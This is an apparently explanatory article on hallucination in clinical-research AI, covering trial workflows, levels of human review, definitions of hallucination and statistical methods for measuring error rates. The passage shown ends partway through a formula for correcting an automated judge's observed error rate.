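# Hallucination rates in clinical-research AI and the reliability needed to work without human review

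## Where is AI used in clinical research, and what would it mean to remove the human?

Clinical research tests medical treatments in people. Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to show a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the drug works and is acceptably safe. Most of that evidence comes from clinical trials, in which participants receive the drug or a comparison treatment and researchers record what happens to them. Trials produce large amounts of text and data, and sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for trials) now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work.

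AI systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present as fact something that is false or that the source does not support. For now, people usually check AI output before anyone relies on it. Checking takes time and reduces the savings expected from AI, so sponsors want to know how rarely a system must err before they can check less. The answer depends on the task and on how much less they would check, since there are several stages between checking everything and checking nothing.

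### Language models, agents and predictive models

A large language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers train it on a large body of writing to predict the next word or fragment, then train it further to follow instructions. Because its output is free text, the same model can summarise a paper, fill in a form or draft a chapter of a report, but it can also produce a made-up study or blood pressure reading.

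An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model selects an action, such as searching a database or running a program. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. An agent can therefore act on a mistake, for example by changing a record or sending a question to a hospital, before anyone checks its work.

Predictive models are older and narrower. They take a fixed set of inputs and return only a score or a class, such as a 30% probability that a participant will drop out. They may often be wrong, but they cannot invent a study, and researchers can compare their scores with what later happened. Adoption figures for "AI" usually cover all of these systems together. The official American label has been even vaguer since an executive order of September 2026, and the FDA (2026) now calls the whole field "super intelligence" on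 its web pages.

### One trial, from literature review to submission

Take an imaginary late-stage trial of a new drug for high blood pressure.

The sponsor's team starts by searching the literature for earlier trials of similar drugs, screening the abstracts and copying results from the relevant papers into a table. In a careful review, two people do this independently and a third settles their disagreements. AI can now rank or screen the abstracts, extract the numbers and draft the summary, but not every team uses it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency*, an observational study of 33 reviews, 12 used no AI. Reviews that used AI as recommended took more working hours on average than the others (667 against 291), but the estimate was so imprecise that it is consistent with either a large decrease or a large increase in hours.

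The next step is to write the protocol, the trial's plan. It sets out who may join, what dose they get and which measurement will decide whether the drug works (the primary endpoint). In this example, the primary endpoint is the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks. Physicians and statisticians write the protocol, and the sponsor's own reviewers, the regulator and an ethics committee examine it. Language models can draft sections, and other tools estimate from health records how many patients would qualify under a given set of criteria. Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which five language models refine a protocol by exchanging objections, but this system has not been prospectively validated.

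To find suitable trial participants, staff at hospitals and clinics traditionally go through patient charts by hand. A language model can search the same records and list people who appear to meet the criteria. A coordinator then opens each chart, and the investigator, the physician in charge at that site, confirms eligibility. This is one of the better-tested uses. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) highlights a randomised comparison on the charts of 355 cancer patients, in which staff working with a language model reached 76.1% accuracy and staff without it 71.5%. The researchers had collected the charts retrospectively, so the result does not show that any trial filled faster.

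Once the trial is running, site staff record blood pressures, medicines and adverse events (any medical problem during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it). Monitors compare these entries with the hospital's records, and data managers send queries about gaps and contradictions. The average late-stage (phase 3) protocol collected about 5.96 million data points in 2025, up from 3.56 million in 2020 (Buntz, 2026, *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns*). Medable, a trial-software company, sells an agent that searches more than a dozen systems for discrepancies, such as a new medicine in the trial database with no matching adverse event in the safety system. The monitor decides whether to pursue each discrepancy.

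That chain could get shorter if AI agents inside electronic health records reported safety signals directly to regulators, a plan that the FDA's former chief information officer, Vid Desai, describes in *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026). Desai expects many false positives, which the agency would have to sort out.

Statistical analysis begins when programmers convert the raw data into a standard format. Statisticians then run the analyses they specified in advance, and a second programmer often rebuilds the key results independently. Buntz reports that at the software company eClinical Solutions, agents now write and run the conversion programs, then show the user a confidence level for each conversion. Our trial would not need it, but sponsors also increasingly use AI to simulate a comparison group when a disease is too rare for a normal one, according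 to a former FDA policy official whom Borfitz quotes.

The results go into the clinical study report, the full account of how the trial ran and what it found. Medical writers draft it, along with short narratives about individual participants, often those who had serious adverse events. Statisticians, physicians and quality-control staff compare the draft with the underlying tables. Language models are well suited to the drafting, which is largely a matter of turning existing data into prose.

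Finally, the sponsor assembles its reports and summaries into a submission, which its regulatory staff check and FDA reviewers then examine. The reviewers have their own AI tool, Elsa, which the agency claimed in late 2025 was used by more than 70% of its staff (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*). A reviewer may therefore read one model's summary of a paragraph that another model drafted, which makes the human checks in between more important.

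### Four degrees of human involvement

In the blood-pressure trial, one small task for a language model is to extract a participant's systolic pressure (the upper number) from a clinic note and enter it in the trial database. The note from the participant's week-12 visit gives two readings, 158/94 on arrival and 146/88 after five minutes' rest. The protocol calls for the rested reading, so the correct value is 146.

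Suppose the trial needs 10,000 such values and the model gets 1% of them wrong, sometimes by taking the arrival reading and sometimes by supplying a number where the note has none. The system flags 600 values as doubtful, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. These figures are invented, and the table generously assumes that a reviewer catches every error they are shown.

| Degree of involvement | Values a person checks | Wrong values corrected | Wrong values left |
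| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Review of a random 5% sample | 500 | about 5 | about 95 |
| Review of flagged values only | 600 | 70 | 30 |
| No review (autonomous use) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under full review, a person opens every note and compares it with the database. The AI saves some typing, and the final error rate depends on how attentive that person is.

Sampling lets the team estimate the error rate and return to full review if the rate exceeds a limit set beforehand. It does almost nothing to correct the data, and it is likely to miss rare errors. If three of the 10,000 values were wrong in a way that could hurt someone, a 5% sample would miss all three about 86% of the time.

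Flagging corrects far more errors for about the same effort, provided that the system flags the values it gets wrong. The 30 remaining errors are in values it did not flag, so reviewers don't see them and can't estimate how many there are unless they also sample the unflagged values. A sensible team would probably combine flagging and sampling, and "partial review" covers either.

Without review, the value goes straight into the database and then into the analysis. People still choose the system, test it beforehand and monitor its overall performance, but no one checks the individual value before it is used. A statistician might later notice an impossible reading of 1,460, but 158 in place of 146 looks ordinary, even though the difference is about as large as the effect one might hope for from the drug. One such error hardly changes the average in a large trial, but the average could change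 considerably if the model took the arrival reading more often in one treatment group than in the other.

There is pressure to move down this table. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, the summary of an expert meeting in January 2026, concludes that reviewing every AI output is "not feasible at scale". It suggests sending outputs to human reviewers according to risk or uncertainty, and using supervisory agents to monitor the primary models, though it acknowledges that these agents add their own complexity and fragility. The conclusion about feasibility is the participants' judgement, and the summary does not measure the cost of full review.

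Sorting tasks by risk is also difficult. BioSpace's *How DIA Is Helping Regulators Turn AI Principles Into Everyday Review Practice* describes a classification that puts data extraction among the low-risk efficiency tools, which get lighter oversight, but in the example above, data extraction supplies the trial's primary endpoint.

### How much of this is in use

Companies' survey answers suggest that many are experimenting with AI but that their use of it is fairly shallow. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development surveyed people at 79 companies between May and August 2024. *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions* (Getz, 2025) reports that 11% of the companies had fully implemented AI in their trial activities and another 22% had partially implemented it. Use varied by task, with 48% reporting at least partial implementation for patient narratives and 32% for clinical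 study reports.

More recent surveys found similar results, though their questions and respondents differ, so they do not form a trend. Bain's *Clinical Trials Face Persistent Challenges and New Opportunities* found that 65% of sponsors and contract research organisations (firms that run trials for sponsors) were piloting AI tools, and 16% were reshaping jobs around them. Medidata, a software vendor, commissioned a 2026 survey of 200 senior managers, which found that a third of organisations used AI in a handful or a majority of their trials. Its *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026) adds that 82% had used AI in trial operations for 18 months or less.

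It is less clear how much checking accompanies this use. Buntz reports that 63% of respondents in the Medidata survey said they mandate human oversight, so over a third did not say so. eClinical's AI chief, Venu Mallarapu, told Buntz that "no agent directly takes an action without human approval" and knew of no customer running fully autonomous agents in trials. But Mallarapu also said that users spend more or less time on each data conversion depending on the confidence the system displays. Approving every item but examining only the doubtful ones carefully is closer to flagged review than to full review, even if the audit trail shows human approval for all of them.

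The FDA's count of submissions with AI components is the main official figure. *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) received three in 2018 and 170 in 2022. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* gives CDER's total for 2016 to 2023 as over 500. *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary* (Abdoo, May 2026) gives a combined total of over 1,000 for CDER and the agency's biologics centre.

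The totals in between are inconsistent. In October 2025, an FDA official put the total for CDER alone at more than 1,000 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA officials*). Two months later, a former official said it was over 800, and *Methodological and regulatory considerations for causal AI in drug development*, a paper from February 2026, also gives over 800. The growth is real, but the exact number is unreliable.

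The count is also probably a poor measure of language model use. IntuitionLabs' *How Many FDA Submissions Use AI?* (2026), from a software vendor, traces the method to a 2022 paper by FDA scientists, who searched filings for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Nearly all the matches were applications to begin or continue testing a drug in people. In 2021 there were 128 of those and only 2 applications to market a drug. The purposes that officials list, such as selecting patients and predicting outcomes, are mostly typical of predictive models. A sponsor whose language model drafted the study report may never mention it, since the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI does not cover regulatory writing.

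Claims that AI speeds up trials need more caution than claims about how widely it is used. Medidata (2026), which sells trial software, announced that 72.9% of "early adopters" in its survey saw shorter trial timelines, based on what managers reported. Saram Consulting, which itself sells AI products to the industry, could find no traceable source for several popular figures, including 35% lower monitoring costs and 40–60% faster recruitment.

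The claims about AI document drafting come from named companies, and *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (October 2026) collects them. Pfizer reports completing first drafts of clinical study reports 40% faster. Merck reports that the time per human-reviewed draft fell from 180 hours to 80, with half the errors, and Novo Nordisk reports a cut from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. All these figures come from companies that use or sell the tools, and no outside group has replicated them. The study with the clearest methods, by Takeda and the software firm Weave Bio, reports a 97% time saving in preparing an application to begin human testing, but it had a sample of two and compared them with an estimate of how long such work used to take.

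## What counts as a hallucination in clinical research?

The earlier definition of hallucination, something presented as fact that is false or that the source does not support, combines two tests. An output is faithful if the documents or data given to the system support it, and factually accurate if it is true, whatever the system was given. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction but notes that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two tests the same.

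An output can pass one test, truth or faithfulness to the source, and fail the other. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. Similarly, a model might summarise a paper on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and add that it is an ACE inhibitor when the paper never mentions how it works. The addition is correct, but a reader will assume it came from the paper, and the next addition may be wrong. If a paper misprints its placebo group as 210 people instead of 120 and the model copies the misprint, the summary is faithful but false, and comparing it with the paper would not reveal the error.

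*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is later asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, the paper classes the answer as inaccurate but not hallucinated, because it matches the training data. If a document says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the model reports that the document says Paris, the paper does class that as a hallucination. The distinction is useful to developers, since newer data can fix the first problem but not the second. It is less useful to a sponsor, because an outdated safety warning misleads its reader whatever its source. The broader definition counts such a warning as a hallucination.

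For much of a trial's data, a model's output can be checked only for faithfulness to the source. The clinic note may be the only record of a participant's blood pressure at week 12, so if the nurse wrote down the wrong number, neither the model nor a reviewer can detect the error.

### Five errors in one abstract

Here is an invented abstract for a trial like the one in the previous section:

> We randomly assigned 240 adults with high blood pressure to the drug or placebo, 120 to each. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure had fallen by 14 mmHg with the drug and 6 mmHg with placebo. Twelve participants on the drug reported dizziness and two fainted. On placebo, three reported dizziness and none fainted. Eighteen participants left the drug group early, and nine left the placebo group.

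A model summarising it could go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | What the model writes | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | "The reduction persisted at 24 weeks." | The abstract has no 24-week measurement. |
| Distortion of a real value | "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 14 mmHg more than placebo." | The difference between the groups was 8 mmHg. |
| Unsupported inference | "Dizziness led more participants to leave the drug group." | The abstract gives no reasons for leaving. |
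| Omission | "Dizziness was more common with the drug (12 participants against 3)." | The two participants who fainted are missing. |
| Mistake of calculation | "Dizziness affected 12% of the drug group." | Twelve of 120 is 10%. |

The distortion may be the hardest of these to spot, because a reviewer who searches the abstract for "14 mmHg" will find it. Distortions can also reverse a statement. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying the FDA rejected an Ebola vaccine when the source article says the agency approved it.

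The sentence with the omission is true and faithful. A reviewer who checks the summary line by line will pass it, and will find the gap only by starting from the abstract and asking what is missing. That is one reason to count omissions separately from hallucinations. (Had the model written that dizziness was the only side effect, it would have made a false statement, which is a hallucination.)

A system can also lower its hallucination rate by leaving more out. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) had four models transcribe 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, three times each. Muse Spark 1.2 made the fewest fabrications, 1,366 in all, but it also left the most fields blank. It attempted only 75.8% of the entries that were hard to read but that human annotators had recovered. Claude Opus 5 attempted 80.1% of them and made 2,211 fabrications. A model should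 decline to answer when the page is blank or unreadable, but people had been able to read these entries.

Calculation and classification errors are borderline cases. If a model reads two numbers correctly but divides them wrongly and reports "12%", it has stated something false as fact, which fits the broad definition of hallucination. Such errors should still be counted separately, because the model read the inputs correctly and an ordinary program can recheck the division. Classification errors are older than language models. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021), a training presentation on the dictionary of medical terms that companies and regulators use to code adverse events, mentions automatic coding software that turned "allergic to CAT scan" into an allergy to cats.

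The words "presented as fact" also distinguish hallucinations from ordinary errors. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, annotators recorded a wrong answer as an ordinary error if it was hedged and as a hallucination if it stated an unsupported claim as fact. Two annotators applied this rule to answers from 17 models and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance up to a maximum of 1, was at least 0.94 for every model). But they had verified answers to compare against, which makes the task easier than judging a clinical note.

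### The dispute over inference

Clinical notes contain many statements that nobody made aloud. Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen. The doctor stops the ibuprofen and orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers, and the model writing the note records "peptic ulcer disease". This is a hallucination under a strict definition that counts any statement absent from the source. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) argues that such an inference is normal clinical reasoning, and that penalising it would push developers towards notes that are technically faithful but clinically incomplete.

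To measure the difference, the researchers had an unnamed language model write notes from 100 transcripts of consultations. A model acting as judge then checked the notes claim by claim. When it was told to flag anything the transcript did not explicitly state, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The researchers then told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it medical dictionaries to consult. These changes cut the rate for the same notes to 9.1%, about a quarter of the first figure and close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

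Inference explains only part of that fall. The paper breaks down one note claim by claim, and the judge changed its verdict on ten of the claims. Five of these were only translations or synonyms, such as "emesis" for vomiting or "lisinopril" for Zestril, its brand name. Few people would call those hallucinations under any definition, so the 35.2% partly reflects an overly literal judge. The second judge's average is close to the human one, but that judge may have flagged different claims than the humans did.

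The second judge also seems to have been too lenient. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains no vital signs. The sample note also records a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the patient said only that they had smoked for about fifteen years. The paper does not list this figure among the note's errors. Trials in chronic lung disease often require a minimum number of pack-years, so the invented figure could decide whether someone is eligible.

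Other researchers define the term more narrowly than either judge did. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking hospital discharge summaries, looks for statements that contradict the patient's record. Read literally, that definition would exclude an invented smoking history if the record didn't mention smoking.

In some trial work, the rules determine what counts as a hallucination because they forbid inference. According to Sharma, a sponsor coding an adverse event may code only what the reporter wrote, without interpreting it or adding information from elsewhere. In one of Sharma's examples, a report says only "glucose of 40", and without clarification the coder must enter "glucose abnormal". A clinician could infer the wrong diagnosis because the report gives no units, and a blood glucose of 40 is dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre but dangerously high in millimoles per litre.

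People find this rule hard to follow. In *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA*, Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025) gave 26 Norwegian safety officers 11 adverse event descriptions to code. One described a worsening of "low metabolism" and a rise in a thyroid antibody. The reference standard included "hypometabolism", but none of the officers chose it, and 20 chose "hypothyroidism". Their choice was reasonable because the Norwegian phrase for low metabolism commonly means an underactive thyroid. Overall, 36% of answers matched the standard exactly. The researchers had picked the descriptions for their ambiguity, so exact matches are probably more common in routine coding.

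A prescription usually gives a drug's brand name, so a model reading it must infer the active ingredient from its own knowledge. Somil and colleagues therefore count an ingredient as a fabrication only if it is wrong.

So whether an inference is acceptable depends on the context of use, and anyone measuring errors needs to decide which inferences to accept before counting. The wording of the output also matters. *Beyond Literal Summarization* gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of acceptable inference, but its sample note omits "likely". Including the word shows readers that the diagnosis is provisional, which addresses much of the strict side's objection.

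### Invention or a different reading?

A similar problem arises in literature reviews when a person and a model extract different answers from the same paper. The model may have invented something, or the paper may support both answers. Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, tried to distinguish these cases. They used a published review of AI in medical education, in which people had answered 17 questions about each of 187 papers. They then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer the same questions. Some questions were simple, such as which country the study took place in. Others required judgement, such as how to rate a study's outcomes on a scale used to evaluate training.

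GPT-4o's answers differed from the human answers in 769 of 3,179 cases (24.2%). The researchers compared both answers with the original paper. In 330 cases both answers were justifiable, and in another 253 the only problem was missing detail or a choice of neighbouring category. Together these made up 18.3% of all the answers. GPT-4o's answer was inaccurate in 48 cases (1.51%), and the human answer in 139 (4.37%). If the researchers had used the human answers as the reference standard, they might have reported that GPT-4o was wrong about a quarter of the time.

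The researchers found no case in which GPT-4o claimed that a paper stated something it did not, but this result depends on how they sorted the errors. They classed some of the model's 48 inaccuracies, such as calling a Bayesian model a deep neural network, as misclassifications. Under the broader definition, a wrong label stated as fact is also a hallucination.

The 1.51% is probably also too low. The researchers checked only the answers that differed, so they would have missed any error that the person and the model both made. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers with the papers. The team had refined its prompts on this set of papers until agreement with the human answers stopped improving, so the result is a poor guide to how the system would do on a new review. Papers on medical education are also rather different from trial reports, where many of the important answers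 are numbers.

The more convincing finding came when the researchers repeated the extraction by hand for five of the questions in 30 papers. The two sets of human answers agreed no better than the human and AI answers did, and they differed on the same questions. Long and colleagues argue that hallucinations would have been spread more evenly across the questions. That may not be so, since a model might well invent more when a paper is vague. Still, if two careful people cannot agree on an answer, a model's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence of hallucination.

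### Severity is a separate measurement

A system that makes 20 harmless errors in 1,000 outputs is probably safer to leave unreviewed than one that makes five errors, two of them serious. Comparing only their overall error rates would favor the second system.

Which model appears to hallucinate less can depend on which fabrications are counted. Somil and colleagues sorted fabrications into three tiers, covering medications, other clinical information and administrative details. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer medication fabrications than GPT-5.6 (530 against 600), but its overall rate across all fields was higher, at 14.75% against 8.91%. Someone worried mainly about wrong drugs might therefore not choose GPT-5.6, despite its lower overall rate.

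A severity rating made for one use may not hold for another. The benchmark puts the prescription date in its administrative tier, whose errors it describes as "wrong, not dangerous". In a trial, a wrong date can make an adverse event that followed the first dose appear to come before it, so the drug no longer looks like a possible cause.

An error that looks minor can also be serious. Sharma warns against "soft coding", which means choosing a milder and vaguer term than the report justifies, such as recording liver failure as raised liver enzymes. That single wrong entry could hide a life-threatening reaction from anyone searching the database for liver failure.

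Some medical definitions count only errors that could alter a clinical decision. The resulting rate is more meaningful, but it omits smaller errors, which may be an early sign that a system is unreliable. Two reviewers who identify the same errors can also report different rates because they disagree about how serious the errors are.

### Is "hallucination" the wrong word?

*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* traces the term "hallucination" to work on sharpening low-resolution images, where researchers wanted the model to add detail that its input lacked. Critics object to applying the term to language models because it suggests a mind that sees things that aren't there.

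Some doctors prefer the term "confabulation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that more precise metaphors would help people understand these systems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, says that clinicians will recognise confident, coherent but incorrect statements as confabulations. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that human confabulations are false memories that fill gaps, produced without intent to deceive. That is closer than hallucination to what a model does when it supplies a blood pressure missing from the note. But the same article describes human confabulation as a breakdown within a conscious system, so "confabulation", like "hallucination", implies a mind.

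*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" in a narrower technical sense, only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one run to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes name the right form of the KRAS protein and sometimes the wrong one. If it named the wrong one every time, the error would not count as a confabulation. Consistent errors may be worse for a trial, though, because repeating the question does not expose them and they can bias all the results in the same direction.

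In 2024, the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "hallucination" wrongly implies that a language model is trying to report what it perceives and occasionally fails. They proposed calling its output "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. This is a reasonable warning against trusting fluent text, but the term does not help reviewers count errors. If it describes how a model produces text, it applies to correct answers as much as to wrong ones.

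The term "hallucination" is adequate here if it describes only the output, not its cause. The lack of an agreed definition is a bigger problem. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and concluded that differing definitions make it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. One of their sources suggests "AI misinformation" as a more precise term, but readers of a study that reported a 9% misinformation rate would still need to know whether that figure included inferences.

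## How is a hallucination rate measured?

A hallucination rate is the number of errors found divided by the number of places where an error could have occurred. Both numbers depend on decisions by the people running the test, so two careful teams can report very different rates for the same model.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) carried out all the steps with human reviewers. The study, often called CREOLA after its reviewing software, measured errors in notes that GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the study started with the company's own note-writing prompts.

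The team first chose 25 mock primary-care consultations from a public collection to test on, and defined its terms. A sentence in a note was a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. An omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Either error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

A test also needs a reference standard. For data extraction, this is usually a table of values that people compile before they see any AI output. A summary has no single right answer, so the CREOLA reviewers compared each note with its transcript and used their medical judgement. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

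Reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages are hard to compare because the transcripts are much longer than the notes. Each note averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions, a ninefold difference. The paper stresses that hallucinations were more often major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but the reviewers found 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

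The 1.47% combines results from 18 set-ups with different prompts and workflows, so it does not describe any single system either. One set-up, which had GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total, while another produced three. The pool also includes notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes.

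### Do the reviewers agree?

Raw agreement between reviewers looks high when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 sentences, but only 10 sentences are flagged by both. They agree on 98% of the sentences (the 10 that both flagged and the 970 that neither did), even though each reviewer flagged only half of the sentences the other did.

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance mentioned earlier, has a simple formula:

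κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, each reviewer flags 2% of sentences. If they flagged sentences at random, both would flag 0.04% and both would pass 96.04%, so chance agreement is 96.08%. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, which is only moderate agreement.

The same thing happens when reviewers flag almost everything. In *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a test of how AI models interpret chest X-rays, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 97.4% of records, but kappa was only 0.515. Both judges flagged nearly every record, so they would have agreed on about 95% of them by chance.

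Asgari and colleagues do not report a kappa, so readers can't tell how many of the 191 hallucinations both doctors marked and how many depended on the senior clinician's decision. A low kappa would have cast doubt on the 1.47% rate, though even a high one would not have proved the doctors right, because two people with the same training can miss the same error.

### How precise is the figure?

A test covers only a sample of the work a system will do, so its result needs a confidence interval, which is a range of true rates compatible with the test results. If the 12,999 sentences were independent, the 95% interval around CREOLA's 1.47% would be about 1.3% to 1.7%.

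Small samples give much wider confidence intervals. One of CREOLA's best set-ups made a single major hallucination in 25 notes, a rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 20%. Showing that serious errors are very rare takes far larger samples, which matters for any decision to remove human review.

### Per statement or per document

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, tested a system at a Taiwanese hospital that transcribes nurses' dictation and uses GPT-4o to turn the transcript into a structured record. When given accurate human transcripts, GPT-4o produced unsupported content at an average rate of 2.35% (95% interval 1.27–3.43%), but 28 of the 327 records (8.56%, 95% interval 5.99–12.10%) contained at least one hallucination. Both figures describe the same output,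 but the first is more useful for estimating how much text needs correcting, and the second for estimating how often a record can be filed as it stands.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. When the researchers replaced the human transcripts with those from their tuned speech-recognition system, the content rate rose slightly to 2.51%, while the share of affected records fell to 7.95%. Both differences are well within the margin of error, but a vendor could truthfully advertise either the increase or the decrease.

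The gap between the per-field and per-document error rates grows with the length of the document. If a system gets each field wrong with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that a document with *n* fields has no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.5% per field, a 1,000-field document has about a 0.7% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of being error-free and contains five errors on average.

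| Error rate per field | Average errors in 1,000 fields | Chance that 100 fields are all correct | Chance that 1,000 fields are all correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% |

A system that is 99.5% accurate per field will almost never produce a perfect long document. Whether that matters depends on which fields are wrong. If most of the errors are trivial, requiring an error-free document may be too strict.

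### Errors that cluster

Errors are rarely independent. A model that reads the wrong column of a laboratory table will get every value from that column wrong, and a model that confuses two visits may misdate everything that happened at both.

When errors cluster in a few documents, the table above underestimates the number of documents without errors. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.5% per field, but all the errors fall in 5% of the documents. Then 95% of documents have no errors, and each of the others has about 100 errors in 1,000 fields. A reviewer who could identify the bad documents would need to check little else. Most of the effort of checking a few fields in every document would go to documents with no errors.

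It is hard to tell from the nursing study whether its errors clustered. On average, more than a quarter of the content in each of the 28 affected records was unsupported. That could reflect clustering, but the records were so short, averaging about 45 characters, words and numbers in the transcript, that one unsupported statement might account for a quarter of a record.

Clustering also widens confidence intervals, because ten sentences from one consultation provide less information than ten from different consultations. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. CREOLA's set-ups mostly reused the same 25 consultations, so each contributed roughly 520 sentences. The article doesn't report ρ, so any value is a guess, but even a ρ of 0.01 would make the variance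 about six times as large and widen the interval around 1.47% to about 1.0–2.0%.

Researchers can avoid guessing by resampling whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated its result, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. The interval reflected the clustering within papers because each draw kept or dropped all of a paper's data together.

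### Why a stress test gives a much higher rate

Researchers at Mount Sinai reported far higher rates than CREOLA's. They gave six language models 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an account of the August 2025 paper, the models routinely explained the invented conditions as if they were real. Medical Economics (2025) gives a top rate of 83%. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt that the information might be inaccurate cut the errors nearly in half.

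Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a warning prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. Adding the warning therefore changed the rate much more than switching models did.

These results are compatible with CREOLA's 1.47%, partly because Mount Sinai counted cases and CREOLA counted sentences. CREOLA's notes had about 29 sentences each, so if its errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. That is much closer to 53%, though still lower.

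Every Mount Sinai case also contained a planted false detail. GPT-5 accepted that detail in 65% of cases, but this rate doesn't show how often real records contain such details. If one record in 1,000 did, GPT-5 would accept a false detail in about 0.065% of records. Ordinary hallucinations, which can occur without a false detail in the record, would add to that figure.

The two studies also defined error differently, and I think this is the most important difference for clinical research.

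 A model that repeats a made-up disease from its input is being faithful to its source. CREOLA's reviewers would have accepted the same sentence in a note if the patient had said it, and several of CREOLA's prompts told GPT-4 to include only what was in the transcript. The Mount Sinai test measures factual accuracy, and it penalises a model for trusting a source that is wrong. (A model that goes on to invent a treatment for the made-up disease fails both tests.)

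Stress tests are good for finding weaknesses and comparing safeguards. A later Mount Sinai study, which ran more than a million prompts on nine models, used more realistic material. It inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of advising a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. A sponsor could run a similar test by planting impossible laboratory values in test records, but the result would not estimate the error rate in routine work.

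### Automated judges

Human review is slow, so many researchers use a second language model as the judge, as in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. *Artificial Authority* describes a test in which physicians took about ten minutes to evaluate each summary of a patient's records, while an AI judge took 22 seconds. Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge records that GPT-4o had written, without a formal human check of its verdicts, so their confidence intervals do not account for any errors the judge made.

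A judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct statements that it passes. The rate it reports mixes real errors with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:
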